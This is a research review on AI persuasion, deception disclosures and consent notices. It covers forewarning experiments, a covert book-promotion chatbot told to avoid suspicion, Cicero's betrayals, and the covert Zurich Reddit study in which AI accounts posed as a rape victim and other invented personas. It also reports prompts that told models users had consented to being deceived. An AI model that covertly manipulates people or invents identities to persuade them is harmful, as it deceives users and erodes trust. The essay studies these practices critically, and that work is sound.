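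A third of the participants received no disclosure. Another third saw a card before the conversation with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot. The rest saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. The disclosure began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and gave the position the chatbot would argue for. It also quoted part of the chatbot's instructions and revealed that they included hiding its aim. Nobody could move past the card for the first ten seconds, and a banner repeated its main point above and below the chat.

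Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. With the intent disclosure, it rose by 6.3 points, which makes *r* 50%. (After adjustment for people's starting opinions and the policy they discussed, the reduction was 6.8 points, or about 54%.)

The null result for the label is more convincing than most null results, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided beforehand how small an effect would have to be to count as negligible. Their data ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it, since 98–99% of the group with no label also knew that they had been talking to a chatbot. In that unlabeled group, 29.5% falsely remembered having seen a label. A label might matter more where people can't tell what they are talking to,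 as on social media.

Participants who had read the intent disclosure reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more than the others. They considered the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a disclosure, so the warning did not work by making them end the conversation sooner. These results fit the theories about counterarguments and recognising tactics better than simple resentment of pressure. However, participants answered the questions about their reactions after rating the policy, so their answers aren't proof of what caused the smaller shift.

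The comparison has two limits that matter for authorized deception. The disclosure combined the chatbot's goal, its method and an admission of concealment, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which of these caused most of the effect. Everybody also knew that the undisclosed chatbot spoke for a campaign, so it was not fully covert. If the savings chatbot posed as an impartial adviser, learning about its commission might surprise people more and reduce its influence by more than half.

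### When people suspect bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, warned people about a chatbot's bias instead of its intentions. They asked 2,144 Americans about six economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant then talked with ChatGPT about one of these beliefs that they held. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

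Before the conversation, some Democrats and Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources that favoured the other party. This warning reduced persuasion by 23%. A stronger version, which added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party, reduced it by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who gave up the belief completely was 34.4% without any message about bias and 22.1% with the stronger message.

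People who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that they dismissed the chatbot or lost interest. So a chatbot's ability to answer people's arguments does not cancel the effect of the warning.

Both messages about political opponents reduced persuasion more than a third message, which stated only that chatbots can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this. This suggests that vague notices may be less effective. The experiment also shows that warnings can have a drawback, because the warning made people less likely to accept a claim that most economists consider true. Their general trust in AI also fell by a small but detectable amount.

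### Shoppers who knew about the promotion

The three teams who studied opinions all found that some warnings worked, but a shopping experiment was much less encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose one book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of about 5,500. A computer had secretly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books that each person saw, so someone who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

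People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first, and 26.8% of the time when a chatbot displayed them first but described every book neutrally. When the chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored books without saying so, people chose one 61.2% of the time.

Another group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of them. They still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time. If the neutral chatbot serves as the baseline, the warning reduction was

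$$r = \frac{61.2 - 55.5}{61.2 - 26.8} = \frac{5.7}{34.4} \approx 17\%$$

The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 12.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.1, so *r* could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37%. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the warning would reduce the chatbot's influence, but could not confirm it.

Making the promotion subtler reduced its effect far more than disclosing it did. In another group, the chatbot was told to be subtle and avoid raising suspicion, and people chose a sponsored book 40.7% of the time. The rate was lower because this chatbot tailored its praise to the customer less often and described the other books more fully than the blatant version did, but its bias was harder to detect. Salvi and colleagues scored participants on how accurately they could name the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average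 was 9.5% with the subtle chatbot, 17.9% with the blatant one and 35.1% among people who had received the warning and could see the labels.

That last figure is remarkably low, given that the labels were on the screen. Warned shoppers may have noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Their choices at the end of the experiment support this. Participants could swap their book for $1, and could reconsider after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and that the chatbot had been steering them. The share who kept their book then fell by about five percentage points, and it fell just as much among those who had been warned. If they had taken in the warning, less of the debriefing would have been new to them, and the fall should have been smaller.

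The comparison between warned and unwarned shoppers is weaker than the others in one respect, because Salvi and colleagues did not randomly assign people from the same pool to the two groups. They ran the unwarned group in January 2026 and the warned group about two weeks later. The unwarned shoppers, like everyone in the study, had also told Prolific that they were willing to take part in deceptive research. If this had already put some of them on guard, the warning would have had less additional effect.

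### Opinions and purchases

| Study | What participants learned before the conversation | Outcome | Warning reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade; some people also learned which side it would take | Political opinions | 48% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The partner is an AI | Opinions on policy | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The partner is an AI with instructions to change their opinion, which they could read | Opinions on policy | 50% |
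| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The chatbot's training data favours the other party | Beliefs about economics | 23–28% |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some books, which have labels | Choice of a book | 17%, not significant |

Some of the gap between politics and shopping probably comes from the stakes. A wrong opinion about the death penalty matters more to people who care about politics than a slightly worse novel does to most shoppers. The older experiments found almost no resistance on topics with no immediate consequences for the participants. Some shoppers may also have understood the warning and still decided that a well-reviewed thriller was a fine choice, even if someone had paid to promote it.

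What people already know may matter as much as the stakes. Most people have heard arguments on both sides of the minimum wage and can recall a few when a chatbot challenges them, but they have no such arguments about five books they have never read. A person who distrusts a political argument can also keep their original opinion, while a shopper has to choose something, and the chatbot's descriptions may be most of the information they have.

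In the savings example, the woman with £5,000 has a strong reason to think carefully, which should make a warning more effective. But if she knows little about bonds, she may not know enough to question a confident account of a state guarantee. The experiments don't show which factor would matter more.

The warnings also differed in content. The bookshop label identified the promoted book, but the chatbot did much of its persuading by adding caveats to the other books or describing them unappealingly. In the researchers' analysis, these two behaviours were the best predictors of whether a customer chose the sponsored book. A customer who discounts the praise for a labelled book is still exposed to the faint criticism of its rivals. The political warnings covered everything the chatbot said, so they gave people a reason to doubt all of it.

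Warned people in the opinion studies may also have been more persuaded than they admitted. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their mind may not want to report that it succeeded. Wood and Quinn found that people's ratings can shift before any message arrives because they don't want to appear gullible, even to themselves. This is less likely to affect people's choice of a book they expect to own, so part of the gap between 17% and 50% could reflect the difference between what people do and what they say. Orchinik and Rand included a donation in one of their experiments, but averaged it with the opinion ratings in their main result.

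None of these studies tested whether a warning protects people against lies. The political chatbots had instructions to persuade people, sometimes with facts and sometimes with emotion, and the one that discussed economics had to be truthful. Outright fabrication was rare even in the bookshop, where the model had no limits on what it could say. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when a chatbot is trying to change beliefs about facts, as with conspiracy theories. A warning could be more useful against falsehoods, because a suspicious person can check them. But most people in a twenty-minute online study have no time to check anything, and a chatbot that is allowed to invent evidence can keep producing it.

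### From a warning to a consent notice

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied a deception notice on the consent form before a conversation with a persuasive AI. Until one does, researchers can only infer the notice's effect on AI persuasion from studies like these, and any value of *r* they borrow from them to correct their own results is partly a guess.

Several differences suggest that a consent notice would have less effect than the warnings that worked. Those warnings came immediately before the conversation, but participants usually answer questions about their age, education and opinions between reading a consent form and starting the conversation. These questions are much like the distraction that cancelled the effect of forewarning in the older experiments. In three further studies, participants filled in a short questionnaire after the warning and waited five to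 ten minutes for the message. On average, the warning again had no detectable effect, although one study found strong resistance.

A notice in a consent form is also easier to ignore than the disclosure Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used. They held people on the disclosure card for ten seconds and kept a banner on the screen throughout the chat. In a consent form, a sentence about inaccurate information sits among paragraphs about data storage and payment, and people who take part in many online studies may skim all of it. Martin and Katz dealt with this in their placebo experiment by having the experimenter read the notice aloud, but that is hardly practical with several thousand people online.

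The vagueness of a typical notice is a less certain disadvantage. The notice does not identify the AI partner as the source of the deception or explain what the partner wants. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a specific accusation of bias worked better than a general statement, but Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning about chatbots worked about as well as one that said which way the chatbot would argue. Even that general warning mentioned chatbots, however. Someone who has read only that "some information may be inaccurate" might suspect the questionnaire, the payment or the purpose of the study instead of the AI partner.

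The effect could also be larger, because "deceived" is a more alarming word than "persuade", and a notice that some partners will lie might make people more careful than any of the warnings in these experiments did. The notice could also make them doubt partners who are telling the truth. However, the study setting may be reassuring. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, a news report on another persuasion experiment, points out that participants who know they are talking to an AI as part of a scientific study may see it as more neutral than they would elsewhere.

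The notice can affect the chatbot as well as the participant. Like Jones and colleagues, Salvi and colleagues mentioned consent in their instructions to the model. For the chatbots that promoted books covertly, they wrote that users had "fully consented to being deceived". Researchers include such lines because a model may refuse or hold back when a task seems to harm someone. A study with a consent notice may therefore have more cautious participants and a less inhibited AI, and the two changes could partly cancel out.

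A direct test would have to keep the chatbot's instructions identical and vary only the consent form. It would also need to be large. Suppose that a chatbot moves people by 12 points without a notice, and that the notice removes a quarter of this, or three points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 0.12 standard deviations, and the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is

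$$n = 2 \times \left(\frac{2.80}{0.12}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}090$$

Adjusting for each person's first rating would reduce the number of people needed. If first ratings explained 45% of the variation in final ratings, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed when planning their study, about 600 people per group would be enough. Costello and colleagues recruited well over 1,200 people for their conspiracy experiments, but gave them all the same notice.

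## Knowing that some partners may deceive, but not which

When a study mixes honest and deceptive partners, the consent notice can also state how many there are of each. The woman with £5,000 might read that half the chatbots will give false information about savings bonds. She then has to decide whether to believe her own chatbot, which may be telling the truth, whereas people in the warning experiments all talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them.

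A notice could help her tell honest partners from deceptive ones, for example by prompting her to ask more questions about the guarantee. Or it could make her more suspicious of every partner, so that she rejects more lies but also more truths. Either change would make the deceptive chatbots less successful, so researchers who measure only that success cannot tell which has happened.

An experiment on phishing (fraudulent emails that pose as messages from a trusted sender) suggests that people can get better at detecting deception when they are told to expect it. In 2013 Parsons and colleagues asked 117 people to manage 50 emails in a role-play, and told only half of them that the study was about phishing. The informed half took longer over their decisions and handled the phishing emails better. They were better at telling fraudulent emails from genuine ones, not just more inclined to call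 an email fraudulent. But an email has a sender's address and links to inspect, while a saver talking to a chatbot has little to go on except what it tells her.

### How a stated share changes suspicion

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, separates the ability to detect deception from the readiness to suspect it. Suppose every chatbot gives the participant some impression of dishonesty, through evasive answers or implausible claims, for example, and call the strength of that impression *x*. It averages 0 for honest chatbots and 1 for deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The two groups overlap considerably, so some honest chatbots seem more dishonest than some deceptive ones.

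A participant who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should suspect a chatbot whenever it is more likely to be deceptive than honest. If *p* is the share of deceivers stated in the notice, and the impressions follow a bell curve, she should suspect it when

$$p\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2} > (1-p)\,e^{-x^2/2}$$

which simplifies to

$$x > 0.5 + \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When half the partners are deceptive, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies midway between the two averages. The rarer deceivers are, the stronger the impression of dishonesty has to be before suspicion makes sense.

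| Stated share of deceivers | Threshold | Deceivers who go unsuspected | Honest partners wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.70 | 96% | Under 1% |
| 20% | 1.89 | 81% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | −0.89 | 3% | 81% |

If the consent form says that 10% of the chatbots are deceptive, the participant fails to suspect about 96% of the deceptive ones, compared with only about 31% if it says 50%. The participant is equally good at recognising a liar in both cases. If people ignore every chatbot they suspect, researchers could therefore cut the measured success of their deceptive chatbots by two thirds just by raising the share stated on the form from 10% to 50%.

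Including honest partners lets researchers tell whether a notice makes people better at spotting deceivers or only more suspicious. Researchers can convert the percentages of deceivers and honest partners that participants suspected into standard deviations on a bell curve, then subtract the honest partners' value from the deceivers'. When participants are told that 50% of partners deceive, they suspect 69% of deceivers (0.5) and 31% of honest partners (−0.5), a gap of 1. When they are told 10%, the values are −1.7 and −2.7, and the gap is again 1. If the notice had improved people's skill, the gap would have grown. With a gap of 2 and equal numbers of each kind of partner, participants would miss 16% of deceivers and wrongly suspect 16% of honest partners, down from 31% for each.

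The best threshold also depends on how bad each mistake is. Losing £5,000 to a bond with a fake guarantee is much worse than passing up a decent one. If the woman considers it nine times as bad, her best threshold at a stated share of 10% drops to 0.5, the same as it would be at a stated share of 50% if both mistakes were equally bad. Studies that use fictitious money remove this reason for caution. A participant may therefore be more trusting in a study than she would be with her own savings, which is the opposite of the notice's effect.

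### What people do when they expect lies

People seem to respond to a stated share less than the formula recommends. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2014) told each participant that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers they were about to see would be telling the truth. As each speaker talked, participants continuously indicated whether they thought the person was lying. The stated share influenced these judgements early on, but all three groups leaned towards belief as the statements continued. In their final verdicts, participants who expected mostly truths still leaned towards belief, but those who expected mostly lies did not lean towards disbelief.

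Truth-default theory, published by the communication researcher Timothy Levine in 2014, would explain this reluctance. According to the theory, people normally believe what they hear without considering whether it might be false. This works well in ordinary life, where most statements are honest, but leaves people open to the occasional lie. They start to consider whether a statement is false only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, or a tip from someone else. A consent notice that mentions deception is also such a prompt.

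Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) considered a different explanation in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, that people believe others because this is the best guess when a speaker's behaviour reveals little. Signal detection theory supports this logic. If the gap between honest and deceptive chatbots shrank from 1 to 0.5, and participants were told that 10% were deceptive, the best threshold would rise to 4.6, which almost no chatbot would reach. A sensible participant would then believe every chatbot and be right nine times in ten.

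The two explanations have different implications for the wording of a notice. If people believe what they are told until something prompts them to doubt it, any mention of deception could matter a lot, while the exact share of deceptive partners would matter much less. If they make a best guess from context, the share should matter, especially when it is hard to tell whether the chatbot is being deceptive. Street and Richardson's results fit neither explanation perfectly, since the share made a difference at first but its influence faded. However, their participants only watched. Someone who can question a chatbot might stay suspicious for longer, or stop sooner if the answers are good.

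Placebo research offers a closer comparison to a consent notice. In 1988 Kirsch and Weixel gave students decaffeinated coffee. They told some that it was ordinary coffee and others, as in a blinded drug trial, that they might receive either kind. The two instructions led to different reactions, and on some measures to opposite ones. Kirsch and Weixel saw this as a problem for drug trials in general, because patients outside a trial know that their doctor has given them a real drug. Not all later caffeine experiments have found such a difference. If it is real, the chatbot equivalent would be that a lie affects people who know it may be a lie differently from people who have no reason to doubt it.

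### The share of lies that people actually meet

The actual share of lies also affects the results, even if nobody mentions it. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, with 568 people in total, that varied this share. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the share of honest messages. It made no difference whether people took part in the conversation or only observed it.

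This can happen without any skill at all. Suppose someone believes 70% of what she hears, whether or not it is true. If half the statements are lies, she will judge 50% of them correctly. If only a tenth are lies, she will be right about 70% of the truths and 30% of the lies, or 66% overall:

$$0.9 \times 70\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 66\%$$

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a paper on automated lie detection, repeats the usual estimate that people detect deception with about 54% accuracy. That figure comes mostly from experiments with equal numbers of truths and lies, so it cannot be compared with the accuracy of participants in a chatbot study where one partner in ten is deceptive.

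### From Diplomacy to a detective game

Cicero, an AI system that Meta announced in 2022, played against people who knew other players might lie to them. Meta designed it for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and may break their promises. Meta entered it anonymously in 40 online games with 82 people, and it scored more than twice the human average. Meta had trained it to be largely honest, but Park and colleagues later described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England and then promised to protect England.

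By joining the game, the players accepted that any rival might betray them, much as poker players accept bluffing. But they were not told that one of the players in their game was an AI. The website mentioned that it took part in AI research, but Meta revealed Cicero's participation only after the research was over. The players therefore consented to being lied to, but not specifically by an AI. In most chatbot experiments, by contrast, participants know they are talking to an AI but not that it may lie.

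A more recent game, *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a study with a known mix of partners. Visitors at an Italian science festival were invited to question two chatbots about an imaginary crime, such as the theft of bank passwords. Players knew that exactly one chatbot was allowed to deceive them. They could ask each one up to four questions before deciding which to shut off. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and the deceptive one could choose when to lie.

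Players picked the deceptive chatbot in 56.6% of the 415 completed games, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Asking more questions did not help, since players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Players who accused a chatbot outright were right less often than those who did not (50.6% against 60.2%), although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

This is a useful measure of ability because every player had to accuse one chatbot and clear the other, so being more suspicious could not improve their score. With the gap of one standard deviation in the worked example, players would choose correctly about 76% of the time. A score of 56.6% corresponds to a gap of only about 0.24 standard deviations. With a gap this small and a stated share of 50%, a participant who met only one partner would miss about 45% of deceivers and wrongly suspect about 45% of honest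 partners.

The chatbots' writing style gave some clues about which one was deceptive. The deceptive chatbot hedged in 30% of its replies, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and answered with a question three times as often. A simple statistical model that used these habits and the length of the replies identified the deceptive chatbot 75.6% of the time. Comparing the players with this model is somewhat unfair, because it had been trained on hundreds of games in which it was known which chatbot was deceptive. Even so, choosing the chatbot that wrote fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time. The players mostly looked for contradictions in what the chatbots told them and seem to have paid less attention to style.

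Nobody in this game was trying to sell the player anything, and shutting off the wrong chatbot had no consequences. A saver at home also talks to only one chatbot and has no truthful one to compare it with.

### A quiz with honest and deceptive advice

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 Americans, built around a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took the quiz alone. Others discussed each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For every question, a computer chose at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one, so the same partner was honest on some questions and deceptive on others. Quiz takers had a reason to care about the truth, because the most accurate earned a £10 bonus.

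Quiz takers read that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". This is a very mild hint of deception, because unhelpful input could just as easily come from ignorance as from a plan to mislead. Quiz takers also weren't told what share of partners might mislead them. Claude received a fuller account of the arrangement than the people it was misleading. Its instructions said that its partner had given full consent and was "aware of this dynamic", meaning that Claude might argue for either answer.

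People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy was 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, to 78.0% and 62.4% respectively.

Claude's lies lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, while its honest advice raised it by 12.2. But people who were alone answered only 29.8% of questions wrongly, so there were more right answers for lies to change than wrong ones for honest advice to correct. Honest advice eliminated about 41% of the errors, while lies eliminated about 22% of the right answers. On this measure, Claude was about half as good at misleading people as at helping them. This doesn't necessarily mean people were suspicious, because someone who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can reject a false answer without wondering about anyone's motives.

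Some quiz takers became more resistant to Claude's lies as the quiz went on. The lies' success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while that of its honest advice showed no detectable decline. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that after people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. People may have learned to distrust Claude, but those who see through a lie probably also know more about the other questions.

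A follow-up with a different model, DeepSeek v3, included financial questions, such as whether most financial advisers earn commission on the products they recommend. Across all topics, honest advice raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6%, and deceptive advice lowered it to 57.8%. Neither experiment had a group that talked to the persuader without reading the hint, so the results cannot show whether the hint protected anyone.

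### Suspecting an advisor and still following it

Real people often follow the advice of a chatbot they suspect, whereas the participant in the worked example ignores it. The students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment learned after every question whether their AI advisor had been right. Those whose advisor had been wrong four times out of four rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still accepted its answer to the last question. They were unsure of their own answer to that question, which made it easier to accept the advisor's.

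Students' opinions and behaviour differed more in the second experiment, which gave no feedback. Students could partly tell an advisor who was always right from one who was always wrong, rating how often each was incorrect at 3.0 and 4.0 out of 7. Yet the two advisors were about equally persuasive on the final question. Researchers who measure suspicion with a questionnaire may therefore overestimate how much it protects participants.

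The students' own knowledge mattered more. Across their four experiments combined, Jones and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but only if people had been confident in their original answer. At 90% confidence, true arguments succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false ones, while at 50% the difference was about one point. In signal detection terms, the gap between honest and deceptive partners depends on the participant as well as the chatbot. For a woman who knows little about bonds, the gap may be close to zero, and a notice could then make her more suspicious without helping her choose whom to suspect.

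Jones and colleagues varied how often the advice was correct (always, half the time or never), but they did not tell students the figure. They report that no earlier study of persuasion by AI models had systematically varied the AI's stated or observed accuracy. Research on simpler systems, which give a number or a yes-or-no answer, has found that people rely more on advice when they read that the system is accurate. No published experiment appears to have told different groups that different shares of their AI partners would be deceptive, so there is no direct evidence of how closely people would follow the formula.

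### What honest partners add, and what they lose

Participants paired with honest partners serve as a control group that has read the same notice as everyone else. Including honest partners also keeps the notice accurate, because a form stating that only some partners are deceptive would be misleading if all of them were.

A study can include honest partners for comparison without warning participants. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* did this by switching everyone from an accurate chatbot to an inaccurate one. But the researchers varied only the order of the tasks, not the order of the chatbots, so trust that people built up early on could have made the later bad advice more effective. Randomly assigning each person to one kind of partner avoids this problem. Mixing truths and lies at random, as in the quiz, also avoids it, although a lie that someone notices may make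 the honest advice that follows less effective.

The drawback of telling participants about the mixture is that honest partners lose influence too. Suppose that an honest chatbot raises a trusting person's rating of the bond by 8 points and a lying one by 14, so the invented guarantee adds 6. Suppose also that people ignore any chatbot they suspect. With the thresholds from the worked example, the results would be:

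| Stated share of deceivers | Honest chatbot | Lying chatbot | Apparent effect of the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 points | 13.4 points | +5.4 points |
| 50% | 5.5 points | 4.3 points | −1.2 points |

If the stated share were 50%, the researchers would conclude that the lie had backfired, even though it worked as well as before on anyone who trusted the chatbot. The example is exaggerated, since people often follow advisors they distrust. But it shows that comparing honest and deceptive partners does not cancel out the effect of the notice, because participants don't suspect both equally. With another group that talked to an honest partner without reading the notice, researchers could at least measure how much influence the honest partners had lost.

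A low stated share disturbs behaviour less, but it makes the study more expensive. If 1,000 people take part and one partner in ten is deceptive, only 100 of them will meet a deceiver. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{900}} \approx 0.105$$

compared with 0.063 if the groups are equal. To get the same precision as an even split of 1,000 people, the researchers would need nearly 2,800.

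Researchers cannot save money by telling participants that 10% of partners may deceive and then using 50%, because participants would have agreed to a smaller risk than the one they faced. A truthful range, such as "between one in ten and one in two", would allow an even split but leave each participant to guess the actual share. A notice that mentions only "some" partners also leaves participants to guess, without giving them any limits. Researchers who use either wording could ask participants before the conversation what share they expect, though the question might make them more suspicious.

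## Covert studies and what they show

Researchers can avoid the side effects of a consent notice by running a covert study, whose subjects don't know that anyone is studying them. The best-known covert study of AI persuasion took place on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, and became public in April 2025. In a larger, partly covert study from November 2026, participants knew that they might encounter persuasive information, but not when, on what subject or from whom.

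### AI accounts on a debating forum

People who post on r/changemyview state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they can award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts that posted AI-written replies as if ordinary users had written them. They described the method and first results in an anonymous draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

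Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models saw only the post. For a personalized reply, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For a "community aligned" reply, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on comments that earned deltas. The software wrote 16 candidate replies each time, an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after at least ten minutes.

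The models were also allowed to invent life stories. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* quotes the prompts from the researchers' pre-registration, the plan they filed in advance. One prompt ruled out lying about "facts and real events" but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and describe its past experiences. According to the forum's moderators, the resulting personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released, and found that 43% claimed some identity or personal experience.

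Another prompt to the profiling model falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent". Jones et al. and Salvi et al. had also mentioned consent to their models, but their participants had agreed to some form of deception.

### From ethics review to withdrawal

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024, as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The Zurich committee's recommendations were not legally binding, whereas an American ethics board could have refused approval. The researchers told nobody on the forum beforehand and knowingly broke its ban on undisclosed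 AI comments.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They said that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The moderators complained to the university. *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team's announcement to the forum's users on 26 April, adds that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

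The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but did not support the moderators' request to stop publication, because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer, who called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and within days the researchers decided not to publish. They later apologised to the forum and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, said they had permanently stopped using the data.

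Some critics objected mainly to the lack of consent, and others to the damage to the forum. Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and how the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The researchers maintained that their bot had done little harm. Trott finds this hard to reconcile with their reason for running the study, that AI persuasion online could be harmful.

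### Eighteen per cent against three

Personalized AI replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, community-aligned ones 9% and human replies 2.7%. According to the draft, the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people on the forum, and its personalized replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular users.

The study captured some things that would have been hard to study with participants' consent. The posters were defending opinions they had chosen to share, on a site they already used, with no payment and no reason to think about experiments. Invented biographies also depend on the reader not knowing that they come from an AI. A claim to have survived abuse would not persuade someone who knew that a chatbot was making it, and participants in most consented studies know that their partner is an AI. The researchers could also observe whether users would notice the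 accounts unprompted, and the draft reports that no user ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. A Reddit spokesperson, however, told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

The headline comparison with humans is much weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not randomise it. They randomly chose which kind of AI reply a post would get, but every post in the experiment got one. The human figure comes from whatever replies people wrote, including careless ones, whereas each AI reply had been selected from 16 candidates. AI replies also tended to arrive early. The draft reports that adjusting for this did not change the result, but no adjustment can account for every difference between the AI and human replies. The researchers could have left a random third of the posts without an AI reply, then compared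 how often posters in each group awarded a delta to anybody. That would have shown whether the AI changed minds that human replies would not have changed anyway.

The comparison between personalized and generic replies is sound, and it shows no detectable benefit from profiling, one of the most intrusive parts of the study. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly seven percentage points worse to ten points better for personalized replies.

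More than half the data is also missing. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that later disappeared, which left 478. If the people who deleted their posts were mostly annoyed or unconvinced, the reported rates are too high. In the worst case, where none of the missing posts would have produced a delta, the overall success rate falls from about 15% to under 7%. That is still above the human figure, so the deletions alone probably don't explain the gap.

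### What a delta measures

A delta is a public award that a poster makes once, if at all, whereas a rating can be taken both before and after a conversation. In one discussion reproduced in the draft, a poster argued that teachers of scarce subjects should earn more, then awarded a delta with thanks for pointing out factors they had ignored. Acknowledging those factors is not the same as giving up the view, and the poster's opinion might have shifted by three points on a 0–100 scale or by forty. Posters could not use a delta to show that they had become more convinced of their original opinion, so the measure could not detect arguments that backfired. No one checked whether the changes lasted.

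The people who award deltas are also unusual, because they have asked to hear the other side on a forum where changing one's mind earns approval. The woman with £5,000 has not asked anyone to talk her out of keeping her savings in the bank, so the 18% is weak evidence about her.

The researchers also could not control who took part. Anyone could read the comments or join the discussion, and many readers presumably left no trace. Jaidka and Ahmed report that users doubted that the researchers could tell whether the accounts they were debating belonged to people. If a poster was a bot, it might award deltas for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Nobody knows how common this was, and the draft gives no estimate.

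No group of posts received honest AI replies, so the study can't measure what its deception added. This is its largest gap for research on deception. The prompts allowed invented personas, and the design doesn't separate their effect from that of a well-written argument. A disclosed AI account making the same arguments without a false biography would have provided the comparison, although the forum would probably have reacted differently to it. The released comments can't fill this gap because the archive doesn't record which model or condition produced each one.

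### Asking a forum instead of a person

The researchers could have asked for something less than individual consent. In Horizons' *Point of view*, an interview about the case, the interviewee says that researchers who work in a community need the consent of whoever has authority over it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article proposes a version of authorized deception for a whole forum. Researchers would ask members whether they would accept some rule-breaking and deceptive posts for the sake of research, without saying which posts or when. The reader also suggests a new forum with permissive rules, but predicts that too few people would join.

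The moderators have said that they would have refused. Even their permission would have been weaker than consent on a form, since moderators can allow a study but can't waive another person's right not to be deceived. If members had been told, those who disliked the idea could at least have stayed away for a few months. The others would have posted knowing that any reply might come from an AI, which is the kind of suspicion the researchers wanted to avoid.

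### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive assistant

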